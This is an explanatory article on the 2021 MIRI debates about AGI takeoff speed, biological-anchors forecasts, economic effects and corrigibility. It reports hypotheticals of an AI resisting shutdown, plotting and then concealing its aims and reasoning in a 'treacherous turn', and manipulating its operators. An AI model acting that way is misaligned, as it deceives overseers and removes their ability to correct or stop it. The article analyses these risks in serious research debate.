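# The 2021 MIRI conversations with Shulman, Cotra, Shah and Tallinn

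## The conversations and Yudkowsky's view, as he put it to Tallinn

The 2021 MIRI conversations are a series of debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hosted them on the chat service Discord between September and November 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued one side of nearly every exchange. He expected AGI to kill everyone unless his picture of the world was wrong in some way. His opponents were mostly researchers at other organisations who took the danger seriously but thought the odds of survival were better.

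MIRI began posting the logs in November 2021. It had posted eight by the end of the year, according to its *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021), and it posted the last on 28 February 2022, according to its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). On 2 March, five participants took questions on the web forum LessWrong. *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), which announced the session, states that they spoke for themselves and not for their employers.

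Rob Bensinger of MIRI turned the chats into posts and, in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting. Light editing fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, moved some messages to make the talk easier to follow, and removed the names of people who preferred not to appear. MIRI calls the result "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The drawback is that readers meet every position in the middle of an argument, framed for whoever had just asked a question. Yudkowsky asked readers not to pick out any one of his points as his main argument, because a different questioner would have drawn different answers.

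*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Rohin Shah at the AI lab DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who had helped build Skype. By 2021 he was also a major funder of AI safety work and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

| Participant | Leading part | Shorter contributions |
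|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | AGI cognition, with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (18–27 September) | Technology forecasting; Shah's log |
| Cotra | AI progress, with Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two logs (20–24 September) | None |
| Shulman | AI progress, with Yudkowsky (21–22 September) | Cotra's second log; technology forecasting; two logs between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo |
| Shah | Alignment failures, with Yudkowsky (6–14 November) | Technology forecasting; the last log between Yudkowsky and Christiano |

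### The vocabulary of the debate

Most of the terms come from two debates that opened the series. In one, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center debated takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years and shows up in the economy first. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. He thought the methods behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would lead to AGI with steady increases in computing power. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that its arrival would probably be a trend break, a jump in some measured quantity well beyond what its past values would predict.

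Shulman and Cotra joined that argument, whose evidence included scaling laws and biological anchors. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and computing power. Biological anchors is Cotra's 2020 method of forecasting when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities from biology.

The other debate was with Richard Ngo of OpenAI, on how hard it would be to make an AGI safe. Yudkowsky told Ngo that even if much else went well, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few developers had AGI. In that time, someone would have to carry out a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from later building an AI that destroys the world. He knew of no such act that people could carry out without an AI's help. An AI that could carry one out would have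 to be a consequentialist, by which he meant a system that searches for actions leading to a chosen outcome.

Such systems are hard to make corrigible, meaning that they accept correction or shutdown even when their builders have made mistakes. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and the moderator of the debate, used a laser analogy to explain why. A plan that reliably hits a small, distant target needs ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it around mirrors. A human trying to switch the system off is another obstacle to the plan, just as fog is. The builders therefore want a plan that gets around every obstacle except a few they put up themselves, which Soares called a very unnatural sort of object.

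Yudkowsky's view rested on his belief in a core of generality, a set of deep reasoning patterns that work across all domains once a training process finds them. Ngo doubted that such a core would matter in practice. Tallinn joined the discussion at this point.

### Slide, edge and fall

On 18 September Tallinn posted a commentary on the Ngo debate as a shared document, saying it was only his impression and quite possibly a misreading. Yudkowsky replied in the margins, and they continued the exchange until 27 September. Tallinn thought Yudkowsky believed in a "pit of generality", a region in the space of possible thinking systems. On this view, an AI that comes close enough to the pit will keep improving until the result is a catastrophe.

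Yudkowsky wanted to separate two claims that this image ran together, and they ended up with three words. The slide is a stretch in which an AI's abilities grow quickly because its developers add parallel hardware, training time or other ordinary inputs. The edge is the level beyond which the system can carry on improving by its own work. The fall is what follows, and confusingly it is a climb, all the way to superintelligence. (Yudkowsky's other image for it, leaving the atmosphere, at least points upwards.)

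Yudkowsky illustrated the edge with a thought experiment about the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that a von Neumann who could think at very high speed, read his own source code and test changes on copies of himself could very likely make the climb, unless he held back for fear of damaging his own goals. An AI well above von Neumann's level would, in Yudkowsky's view, certainly be past the edge. He was less sure about AIs below that level, though he thought a system somewhat less intelligent than a human might manage the climb if its parts were more modular than a brain's and easier to test one at a time. Tallinn liked the thought experiment, partly because it made the edge more concrete and partly because it implied that an AI making the climb would face its own alignment problem.

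Yudkowsky was confident about the fall but much less sure about the slide. "If you slide far enough, you go over the edge and fall", he wrote, and he did not expect the fall to take years. The slide might last months or "maybe even a couple of years", and if it went on much longer, he would wonder why a better-scaling method had not come along and started a new slide. He did not claim to know whether a system would cross the edge during a slide or after it, and he allowed for a long period in which odd, half-capable AGIs affected the world.

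Yudkowsky noticed that being loose about when the slide begins makes it easy to cheat. If everything went wrong in a single day, a believer in gradual progress could say afterwards that the slide had begun in 2011 with DeepMind, although measured by economic growth, no slide had begun by 2021. But the same looseness also helps Yudkowsky's side, because his view allows anything from no slide to a couple of years of one. It therefore predicts little before the edge, which is the only time anyone could check it.

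### Evolution, board games and AlphaGo

The main evidence for the pit is the human species. Evolution made fairly small changes to an ape's brain and, in Tallinn's telling, there were rovers on Mars soon afterward. Tallinn more or less accepted this, but he was puzzled about why humans had then stayed at the edge.

Yudkowsky had three candidate answers, depending on the timescale. Perhaps humans did not get high enough before natural selection stopped rewarding further gains. Perhaps the people who push the species a little further, by inventing science for instance, capture too little of the value they create. Or perhaps humans have not stayed at the edge and are going over it by building AGI. Tallinn replied that he could imagine a far sharper edge, where evolution itself did most of what was needed to cross it, without a wait of some 100,000 years while people accumulated the culture they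 needed to build new minds. Yudkowsky roughly agreed that this was "something of a hint or a gentle caution". He added that engineers had already built intermediate things, such as GPT-3, that evolution could never have reached, so evolution's delay might be a poor guide to how long engineers would be delayed.

Tallinn thought this missed the point. He argued that natural selection would have favoured a superintelligence whose only goal was to copy itself, so a lack of reward could not explain the halt, which lasted at least ten thousand human generations. AI research had also spent years on the slide, which looked to him like independent evidence that the slope was not very steep. Yudkowsky did not answer this. Readers of the published log objected that ten thousand generations is a very short time for evolution, and that culture had simply begun to change faster than genes could. That weakens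 Tallinn's inference a good deal, because a process as slow as natural selection could pause that long at the top of even a steep slope.

Yudkowsky had long held that the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on any sensible scale of possible minds, which suggests that an improving AI will pass quickly from one level to the other. Yet board-game programs took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of champions. Yudkowsky called this the number one argument for a relatively slow takeoff, and cited the game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lost to Lee Sedol in their 2016 match. A program that had jumped past the human range should have lost no games. AlphaGo lost one and won the other four, so it was somewhere near the top of that range when it played.

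Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo as a jump, while Christiano counted it as evidence for continuity. Tallinn leaned towards Christiano's view because playing strength, measured by Elo rating, had reportedly risen quite smoothly. Yudkowsky found this suspicious. He asked why, if the trend was so plain, skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee, and who had predicted that AI would beat top players at Go within a couple of years. He suspected that historians of a technology go back and find data points that nobody was discussing at the time, which makes the published curve neater than any drawn in advance. He also granted that he might be misremembering, or that the trend had been visible and hardly anyone had looked. A quantity can rise smoothly and still surprise nearly everyone, in which case the smooth trend gives little warning.

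### Which products feed the economy

Christiano argued that the emergence of human intelligence looked so abrupt because evolution was not trying to produce general intelligence, whereas an industry would be. Tallinn was not persuaded, replying that driving fast towards a cliff does not cushion the fall. Yudkowsky restated Christiano's argument more generously: evolution stumbled on a jet engine, but an industry that earns money from speed will build propeller planes first. He accepted a weak version of this, with GPT-3 as a paper aeroplane, but did not accept that propeller planes would double world output in four years before somebody scaled them up to jets.

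His reason was that only some products make an economy more productive. He argued that the core of an economy consists of self-reinforcing cycles, in which better steel makes better machines, which farm more land, which feeds more steelmakers. Other goods please their buyers but don't increase further production. A time traveller who sold synthetic gemstones in the Middle Ages might raise measured output without making the economy more productive, whereas one who taught cheaper ways of making iron would set off growth. His modern example of the gemstones was AI companions. He expected entrepreneurs to favour such goods because they are easy and legal to sell. Core production is often held back by a lack of permission, and in many places no technology can get a house built for that reason. He wrote that the world might end while some firm was still trying to land its first big contract for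 AI bricklaying.

Tallinn had already offered counterexamples to the idea that bureaucracy would hold AI back: Apple under Steve Jobs, Elon Musk's companies, and China under Deng Xiaoping. Yudkowsky answered that many of these took longer than four years, and that not all of that time was spent waiting for someone to think of something. Tallinn had looked up China's growth under Deng and found the curve less exciting than he had hoped. He still believed that American-style bureaucracy would not be a great obstacle for some people and organisations. He had no reply to the point about gemstones, though he felt that Christiano would want to make one. Shulman soon replied with a list of industries.

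Tallinn's remaining doubt seems the right one to pursue. The argument makes it likely that the easy money goes outside core production first, but AI stays out of core production altogether only if the obstacles hold in every large economy at once. The fall doesn't depend on any of this either. The distinction matters because it removes the years of visible, institution-changing growth that would serve as a warning in a slow takeoff.

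### The turn, and the middle future

Yudkowsky also described how he expected a treacherous turn to happen, in which a system that has appeared cooperative openly pursues other goals once it is strong enough. He expected a system nearing that point to plot at first where its operators could see it, then to conceal its aims, and to act only when it was confident of winning. He regarded this order of events as guesswork but thought the ending would be the same if the order differed.

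Tallinn could picture the visible plotting, because a program that searches for high-scoring actions will also find harmful ones. He had once demonstrated this with an exhaustive search on a small grid, in which the search could also vary the state of the off button. The demonstration changed the mind of a prominent researcher from AI's older, logic-based school, who had thought the whole problem was silly science fiction. Tallinn had no similar example for the step to concealment. He repeatedly asked for a concrete account of how training would produce it, and predicted that without one most machine-learning researchers would dismiss the story as treating a program like a person. Yudkowsky then broke the path into five stages. Tallinn could match the first four to known algorithms, including one in which a system hides its actions. He could not have programmed even a toy example of the last,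 in which the system also hides its reasoning, and Yudkowsky agreed that this stage was much harder to specify.

Tallinn suggested that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would deny that GPT-3 lacked any core of generality. On that view, even the most advanced thinking is pattern matching, and GPT-3 was merely underpowered. Yudkowsky declined to argue the point because he did not trust Anthropic or DeepMind enough to discuss specifics with them.

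In notes in the same log, Soares tried to identify what was missing from the whole debate. He thought Yudkowsky's confidence about the far future was easy enough to follow, and that Yudkowsky claimed little about the near future. What remained unexplained was his confidence about the "middle future", when the first dangerous systems appear. Yudkowsky seemed sure that a qualitative gap separates the systems that can decide humanity's fate from predecessors that hardly matter. He also seemed sure that developers will cross that gap in a world much like the present one, before everyone is ten times richer and the major governments have their own AGI projects.

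Soares thought Ngo kept asking what this view was based on and kept getting answers about something else. It was not enough to show that sufficiently intelligent systems pursue outcomes coherently, because the claim had to hold for the least capable system that could make a difference. The success of GPT-3 also looked like evidence against a hidden core. Soares guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence came partly from the theory of consequentialism and partly from trying to imagine concrete plans for saving the world, and finding that every plan powerful enough to work needed an AI close to the dangerous kind.

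Soares also wrote out the reply he expected from Ngo, that such exercises assume today's politics and the future tends to take unexpected turns. His imagined Yudkowsky answered that the turns people proposed were suspiciously pleasant, with politicians coming to understand AI and the great powers cooperating. Soares did not know what Ngo would say next, but he hoped Ngo would name specific futures that looked promising, so that Yudkowsky could either find the fault in them or change his mind.

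## Shulman and Cotra on progress, the economy and dates

On the evening of 21 September, Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed what AI could do for the economy before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky thought a lack of permission would keep AI out of core production. Shulman did not believe regulation could stop every large gain in GDP, and he went through the official industry breakdown of the American economy to show how much of it was open to AI.

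Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars. The law already allowed robotic factories, and a company that disliked one country's rules could build in another. The cost of getting robots to do the remaining tasks had stopped Tesla from automating its factories further. Amazon's warehouses faced few rules and were short of good robotics software. Software was an industry of nearly half a trillion dollars whose inner workings almost nobody regulated, and finance, at over a trillion, had room for AI in sales and management. Even in medicine and law, one licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and so serve many more people. Shulman thought that large numbers of very charismatic chatbots, selling things, coaching manual workers and doing much of the rest of his list, would be enough to more than double GDP. His estimate allowed for Baumol effects, in which the sectors that machines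 cannot speed up take a growing share of spending and hold back GDP.

But he expected broadly human-level AGI to lead, in less than a year, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. The economic gains would come earlier, from systems with weaker general intelligence but other advantages, such as far more experience than any person. As AI became more useful, the wages of AI and hardware researchers would rise, and much of the new capacity would go into the intelligence explosion.

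### Teaspoons of disaster

Yudkowsky objected to the style of reasoning more than to any item on the list. Applied to early 2020, he argued, it would have predicted that with so many countries and so much urgency, somebody would build Covid vaccine factories well before the American regulator approved the vaccines, and sell doses to whoever would pay. That prediction sounds as sensible as Shulman's, but it failed. He compared Shulman's account of the economy to a recipe that lists cheerful ingredients but "doesn't say how many teaspoons of disaster to add".

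Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are in the most regulated tenth of the economy. He had also bet, correctly, that vaccine approval and deployment would be historically fast, although he lost an even-odds bet on whether the United States would control the pandemic. He argued that the historical figures for GDP and AI progress already included a normal rate of disasters. Cotra made a more general version of this argument the next morning, saying that past trends resulted from everything that happened in the world, including the stupidity, so anyone who extends them already allows for it.

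In the comments under *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a reader argued that the vaccine analogy doesn't fit Shulman's case, because Yudkowsky had described many chances for governments to get round one heavy barrier, whereas Shulman had described many openings with no such barrier. That seems right. But Cotra's principle is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't specify which trend to extend. World output has grown by a few per cent a year, a rate that already reflects the world's folly, and extending that trend gives Yudkowsky's forecast of business as usual. Shah made a similar point that morning, noting that choosing between steady growth and accelerating growth takes a lot of intuition.

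They made a little more progress on particular cases. Yudkowsky said that Amazon could not ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman replied that Amazon could still take plenty of market share, and complained that Yudkowsky's favourite example, AI companions, understated the permitted market by more than a factor of ten. Yudkowsky's own candidate for a boom was machine translation, which could open labour markets across borders. Shulman thought it would create hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year, but Yudkowsky had been looking for that boom since GPT-2 in 2019, and it hadn't happened.

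Earlier that day, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had discussed some of the same questions. Cotra pointed out that Google already used machine learning to distribute work among its chips, and that programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Neither had needed a regulator's approval. Yudkowsky doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world GDP much. But he conceded that if AI came to improve the whole cycle of chip manufacturing, it would matter far more to a fast takeoff than the economic effects he usually pictured.

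### Elephants, rodents and primates

Shulman leaned towards the view that humans are intelligent mostly because they have more of what other primates have. If so, adding computing power to existing AI methods looks more promising. The alternative is that a single new algorithm made humans intelligent, in which case a single discovery might do the same for AI.

His evidence came from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts neurons in the brains of different animals. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and about 1.1 in primates, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 40 times as heavy in a rodent but only about 13 times as heavy in a primate. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76, yet the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex. Signals also take less time to cross a small,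 dense brain. Shulman regarded all this as an improvement in hardware. Birds have something similar.

Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, which looks like a problem for Shulman's argument. But 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where they seem to control the trunk, and the human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. Shulman also suggested that elephants benefit less from intelligence. In people, the correlation between IQ and success at work may be 0.6 for doctors and 0.2 for those doing simple manual work, and he guessed it would be 0.1 or 0.05 for an animal without hands. He admitted that these explanations were "still not fully satisfying", partly because brain volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influence on human cognitive ability.

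Yudkowsky countered that if larger brains reliably made animals smarter, large dinosaurs should have become highly intelligent before hominids did, because a big animal spends a smaller share of its energy on a brain of a given size. Since they didn't, he concluded that hominids must have had better neural algorithms. Cotra replied that this was an argument for some innovation between dinosaurs and primates, but not for one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the second in the same way.

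The next day she asked why AI's equivalent innovation should lie in the future, when it might already have happened with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. Yudkowsky later answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not need an unprecedented kind of steel to fly. That is a fair defence of the possibility of a jump, but it leaves the hominid example as much weaker evidence that one is coming.

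### A separate miracle

Shulman next argued that large jumps are rare in the history of technology. The research project AI Impacts had collected long data series and searched them for sudden leaps. Nuclear weapons were one of the most extreme cases it found, but even there the world's largest military spender built them first, and the big gains in destructive power per dollar came over the following decade.

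Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed on 22 September, and Shulman concluded from this record that with thousands or millions of people contributing, most advances are small enough to average out, in computer science as elsewhere. He already expected wild acceleration near the end, as AI improved its own hardware and software. He thought a large probability penalty should apply to the further assumption that somebody would, at exactly that moment, find an algorithm with an unprecedented jump in performance and no weaker predecessors, which he called a "separate, additional miracle".

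Yudkowsky did not think the lengths of bridges had anything to do with minds. He pictured Shulman and Christiano at the dawn of the hominids, measuring how high various species could fly to calculate whether any would ever leave the atmosphere. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," he said. He argued that anyone could fit the event into a grand story about travel afterwards, but that the story would not have helped people predict it at the time.

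Cotra thought he had misread the comparison. It assumed only that people work hard to improve both AI and bridges, not that the two are alike, so one can ask how often such work produces a sudden large gain. She then used the aeroplane example against him. On Christiano's view, new technologies start as poor prototypes and change the world only after years of investment. AI may already have had its equivalent of the first flight at Kitty Hawk, perhaps in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. Commercial aviation took decades to develop after the first flight, and AI would now be somewhere in the equivalent period.

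Christiano, Ngo and colleagues continued the discussion from 23 September to 2 October, and Bensinger pressed them on why the first AGI should be a poor prototype. He saw the power of the first AGI as a question of computer science. Suppose an alien had told someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make bombs able to level a city. To guess whether such a bomb might also destroy the Earth, that person should have thought about physics and ignored the history of boats and buildings. Bensinger thought the record of steam engines and telescopes hardly counted, because humans already prove that general intelligence can take over a planet. He compared relying on that record to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

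If about one technology in twenty had made a sudden leap, Shah would give AI a 5% chance of making one and revise that as he learned more. "Totally new physics" would be a good reason to revise it, but he saw nothing comparable that set AGI apart from larger neural networks. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, had a related worry. If ignorance of the underlying facts was enough to put the chance of a breakthrough above 5%, he did not see how to avoid saying the same about countless start-ups that promise to transform their industries. On both views, a higher estimate for AI requires showing that general intelligence is a different kind of thing, and Soares had identified this as the gap in Yudkowsky's case a few days earlier.

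Yudkowsky argued that gradualism fails for people too. Steve Jobs, he said, could not find anyone 90% as good to take over Apple, despite having almost unlimited money to offer. Yudkowsky himself had spent years writing essays in the belief that a world of billions must contain many people who could become much like him, and he thought the gamble had largely failed. Shulman was not surprised, because ordinary statistics imply that people who are extreme on several partly independent traits are extremely rare. The same kind of data led him to expect the leaders in a new technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. He also expected human-level AGI to lead to an intelligence explosion in under a year, so a lead of that size could be decisive.

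### GPT-4 and the missing bet

Scaling laws offered something that could be tested sooner. Researchers had published them before GPT-3, and Cotra noted that they had predicted its performance. Shulman said the laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him pretty confident about the next couple but not about ten more.

Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. He thought, though, that a single break in a trend could lose people who bet on trends more credit than all their successes had gained them. He also distrusted how people reinterpret a trend after it breaks. In 2000 everyone admired the yearly rise in processor clock speeds, and when that stopped, people redrew Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power) with different axes. He feared the same would happen with "mixture of experts" models, which have huge numbers of parameters but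 use only some of them at a time. If one did something impressive, people would celebrate it as a success for scaling, although the scaling laws had not predicted it. Shulman replied that the experiments behind those laws held the architecture fixed, so predictions based on them did not apply to such models.

They then worked out what GPT-4 should be like. Yudkowsky put the training cost of GPT-3 at $12 million and supposed that someone would spend $120 million on its successor two years later, a factor of ten. He first assumed that efficiency would double every year, for another factor of four and a total of 40. Shulman pointed to an OpenAI estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 in two years, so the total is roughly 30.

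Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if a model with 30 times the effective computing power improved on benchmarks as the graphs predicted but seemed hardly smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected models to keep seeming smarter as their scores rose, as they had before. They therefore disagreed about the next few years, though Yudkowsky thought this was much more likely to happen somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than at the very next step.

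Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would convince him that Yudkowsky's view of AI progress was right. Shulman said he would need to see huge kinks in the graphs of AI performance on programming or on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The kinks would have to come from one local discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer (the 2017 design behind the GPT models), not from more data or computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his own view than on Christiano's, but he did not think they required anything much bigger than the transformer, and he did not predict them within three years.

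Cotra tried hardest to turn the disagreement into a bet. She proposed betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would, within two or three years, break above the trend that links model size to performance. The basket suited Yudkowsky's complaint that he expected some trends to break but could not have said in 2015 that Go would be one of them. He still declined, partly because he doubted that he and Christiano could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected both of them to look up the same trend lines and arrive at the same numbers. He thought benchmark trends tend to continue, if only because researchers aim at the benchmarks. He expected the link between the scores and real intelligence to fail instead, and that is hard to measure.

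Christiano found this exasperating. He said that if the two of them agreed about everything until the end, Yudkowsky could not also claim that events kept surprising people like Christiano. Shah had offered a kinder diagnosis, that the two views make different predictions only once general intelligence appears, so no earlier bet could distinguish them. But Yudkowsky did expect somewhat more upward breaks than Christiano, and a basket of bets at suitable odds could have tested that.

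Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to giving opposing odds when they discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world output was growing by 7% a year. Yudkowsky guessed that the chance of a proof before the end of the world was 40% if the end was about five years away, and 65% if it was further off. They didn't agree on a bet, and went on to discuss how large a gain a single clever idea could bring.

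### Biological anchors

Cotra's own forecast came from her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She began by estimating how much computing power it would take to train such a system, using six comparisons with biology. One is based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another, the evolution anchor, is based on the far larger amount performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. For the others, she started with a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used experience with machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train.

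She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' willingness to spend, to estimate when developers could afford each anchor's amount of computing. After weighting the anchors, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Yudkowsky published his attack in December 2021 as a fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projects strong AI for about 2010 by comparing computers with the brain. Yudkowsky's main objection is that the resources a brain uses are almost no help in predicting when people will learn to build a mind. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected new ideas to change the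 resources AGI requires at unpredictable times. He wrote that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another such estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Apart from this objection, he thought Cotra's dates were too late, based on his own model.

Moravec's forecast is weaker evidence than the dialogue makes it seem. Christiano and colleagues had looked up the passage during their September argument. Moravec had written that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Yudkowsky treated the first date as the forecast for AGI, but Cotra thought Moravec had meant readers to look at the cheap machines, because researchers would need to experiment with them.

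Karnofsky answered on 23 December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, and according to MIRI's summary he thought Moravec's predictions looked good in hindsight. He mainly argued that Yudkowsky had attacked assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had not assumed that today's deep learning would lead to AGI, and Karnofsky read her estimate as a soft upper bound on the date, not a point estimate. If brute-force training would probably be affordable by some year, better ideas could only bring the date forward. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method on these grounds while accepting most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out to him. He also drew support from a more pessimistic version of the calculation, described in his *Replies to Ancient Tweets*. It assumed slower hardware progress, with a cap on how far efficiency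 could rise, and still gave a 50% chance by 2100.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of a soft upper bound. The Open Philanthropy character in his dialogue suggests it, then has to concede that building AI without knowing how might take more computing power than the report allows for, in which case 2050 is not an upper bound either. Yudkowsky also thought that a long, careful report would lend authority to its central date, however many warnings came with it. Raymond D set this complaint beside a passage in which Karnofsky says that people with other reasons to expect AI soon need not change their minds. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky are closer than their tone suggests, since neither thought the report gave such people a good reason to expect AGI around 2050. But Yudkowsky's worry about authority is hard to dismiss, because Karnofsky also called the method the biggest input to his own thinking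 about dates, apart from trust in other people's views.

Alexander took a middle position. He defended Cotra against the charge that she had ignored new ideas, noting that her model includes algorithmic progress, which covers finding more efficient ways to do things that are already possible. However, the model assumes this progress is steady, and Yudkowsky's point was that the important ideas do not arrive at a steady rate. Alexander thought the report deserved more than zero weight if computing power drives AI progress fairly reliably, but it did not change his view very much.

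## Shah's case against near-certain doom, and the argument over governments

Shah wrote a newsletter that summarised alignment research. On 6 November 2021 he emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their debate and asked them to check it. The emails led to a discussion that ran until 14 November. MIRI published it as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

Shah ended the draft with his own opinion. He agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that plans with a large effect on the world require it, and that people will end up building AI systems that make such plans. But he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, for three reasons that he kept in the published version, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022).

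One of Shah's reasons for doubting near-certain doom was that some measures raise the level of intelligence at which the alignment problem becomes fatal, without solving it. For example, if an AI only writes plans and people carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for those people to foresee its consequences. Such measures might work until AI is capable enough for a pivotal act. Shah also saw a real chance that the AI's reasoning would serve a good enough goal without much special effort, and he expected people to coordinate to some extent against the riskiest projects.

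Ngo had suggested that fairly safe AI systems might do alignment research. In his draft summary, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky considered this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky objected that it was not plausible at all. He argued that an AI that did enough alignment research to matter would already be doing dangerously powerful work, so asking for a safe one was like asking for "nonwet water". Shah corrected the summary but wished the debate had spent longer on this point. He expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to consequentialist planning, so there could be useful systems before that point.

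### Tools for looking inside a network

Yudkowsky asked what a safe AI that helps with alignment research would do. He suspected that optimists stay vague because this lets them change their picture of the AI to suit the question. They can picture it handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Shah replied that he found stories of doom just as vague. They were specific about what a hostile superintelligence would do, but not about how people had built it or why it was hostile.

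Shah gave three examples. An AI assistant could inspect a neural network, run experiments on it and label its parts with short phrases, pictures or paragraphs that people understand. It could also rewrite the whole network as readable code. Or it could search for inputs that would make another AI behave badly, which developers could use for testing or further training. Shah thought such assistants would need a lot of knowledge about how networks represent human concepts, but would not need to be very general or goal-directed.

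Yudkowsky had a list of similar ideas and said that, at the usual success rate of about 5%, testing 60 of them might produce three that worked. But he thought better insight into AI systems would only give people stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill them, without a way to stop them. Shah pointed out that training on the bad cases does change the system. Yudkowsky regarded this as another trick with the training objective. Such tricks had always been part of the plan, and he did not expect them to be enough.

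Yudkowsky also answered the argument that evidence of danger could persuade a developer to stop. He imagined a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by building its own model of them. Its developers train it on every video game, on huge amounts of text and images, and on physical tasks with robots. It learns to plan around people as it learned to plan around the enemies in Super Mario Brothers, and it starts trying to manipulate its operators. DeepMind recognises the warning sign but can only train away the visible behaviour, while AGI keeps getting easier for everyone else to build. Shah accepted that this would end badly if nobody had a real fix and no agreement stopped the race. He concluded that they mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to find a real fix.

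### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Shah asked why developers could not train an AI on human judgments about the right thing to do. In his example, the AI drafts replies to tweets and emails, and users rate the replies. Yudkowsky replied that people can rate outputs safely only while the AI is too weak to harm or fool them, whereas a pivotal act requires very different work. He argued that developers cannot collect ratings for a billion nanomachine designs, because the first bad design from a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the raters.

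Shah agreed that this gave no particular reason to expect safety, but he saw no strong reason to expect disaster either. He argued that nobody would accept that a self-driving system trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky conceded that learning can carry over to very different settings, since humans evolved on the savannah and later went into space. But he claimed that an AI's ability to pursue goals would carry over to the dangerous tasks and its corrigibility would not.

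Soares gave the best argument for this difference the next day. He said that every task an AI trains on rewards the same general patterns of effective thinking, which are simple enough for mathematicians to describe. Human values, he said, are harder to describe, most tasks do not depend on them, and training touches on them much less directly. Shah answered that predicting text from the internet involves a lot of human values, and that training on human ratings is not far removed from them. Shah's answer is a good reason to expect an AI to understand what people value, but a weaker reason to expect it to act on those values.

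### Two meanings of corrigibility

Shah doubted that corrigibility was as unnatural as Yudkowsky said, and gave cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a counterexample. In CIRL, an agent tries to maximise what a human wants without knowing what that is. Write *U* for a possible description of the human's wants. The agent starts with a probability P(*U*) for each description and a model P(*o* | *U*) of how a person with those wants would behave. When it observes behaviour *o*, it updates by Bayes' rule:

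P(*U* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *U*) × P(*U*)

It then chooses the action that scores best on average across the descriptions it still thinks possible. This gives the agent reason to ask useful questions, to be careful about anything irreversible, and to prefer actions that look good under every likely *U*. These habits follow from the agent's uncertainty about something it cares about, so nobody has to program them in separately.

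Yudkowsky said that he would behave the same way if he woke up in an alien world, and that he was not corrigible. The agent accepts correction only while it can learn from it. Once it is confident about *U*, it will not let anyone switch it off. That does no harm if its model of human behaviour is right, but then the agent didn't need to be corrigible. If the model is wrong, the agent can become confident in the wrong goal and resist correction just as firmly. Soares said the purpose of corrigibility is to survive a failure to do the job right the first time.

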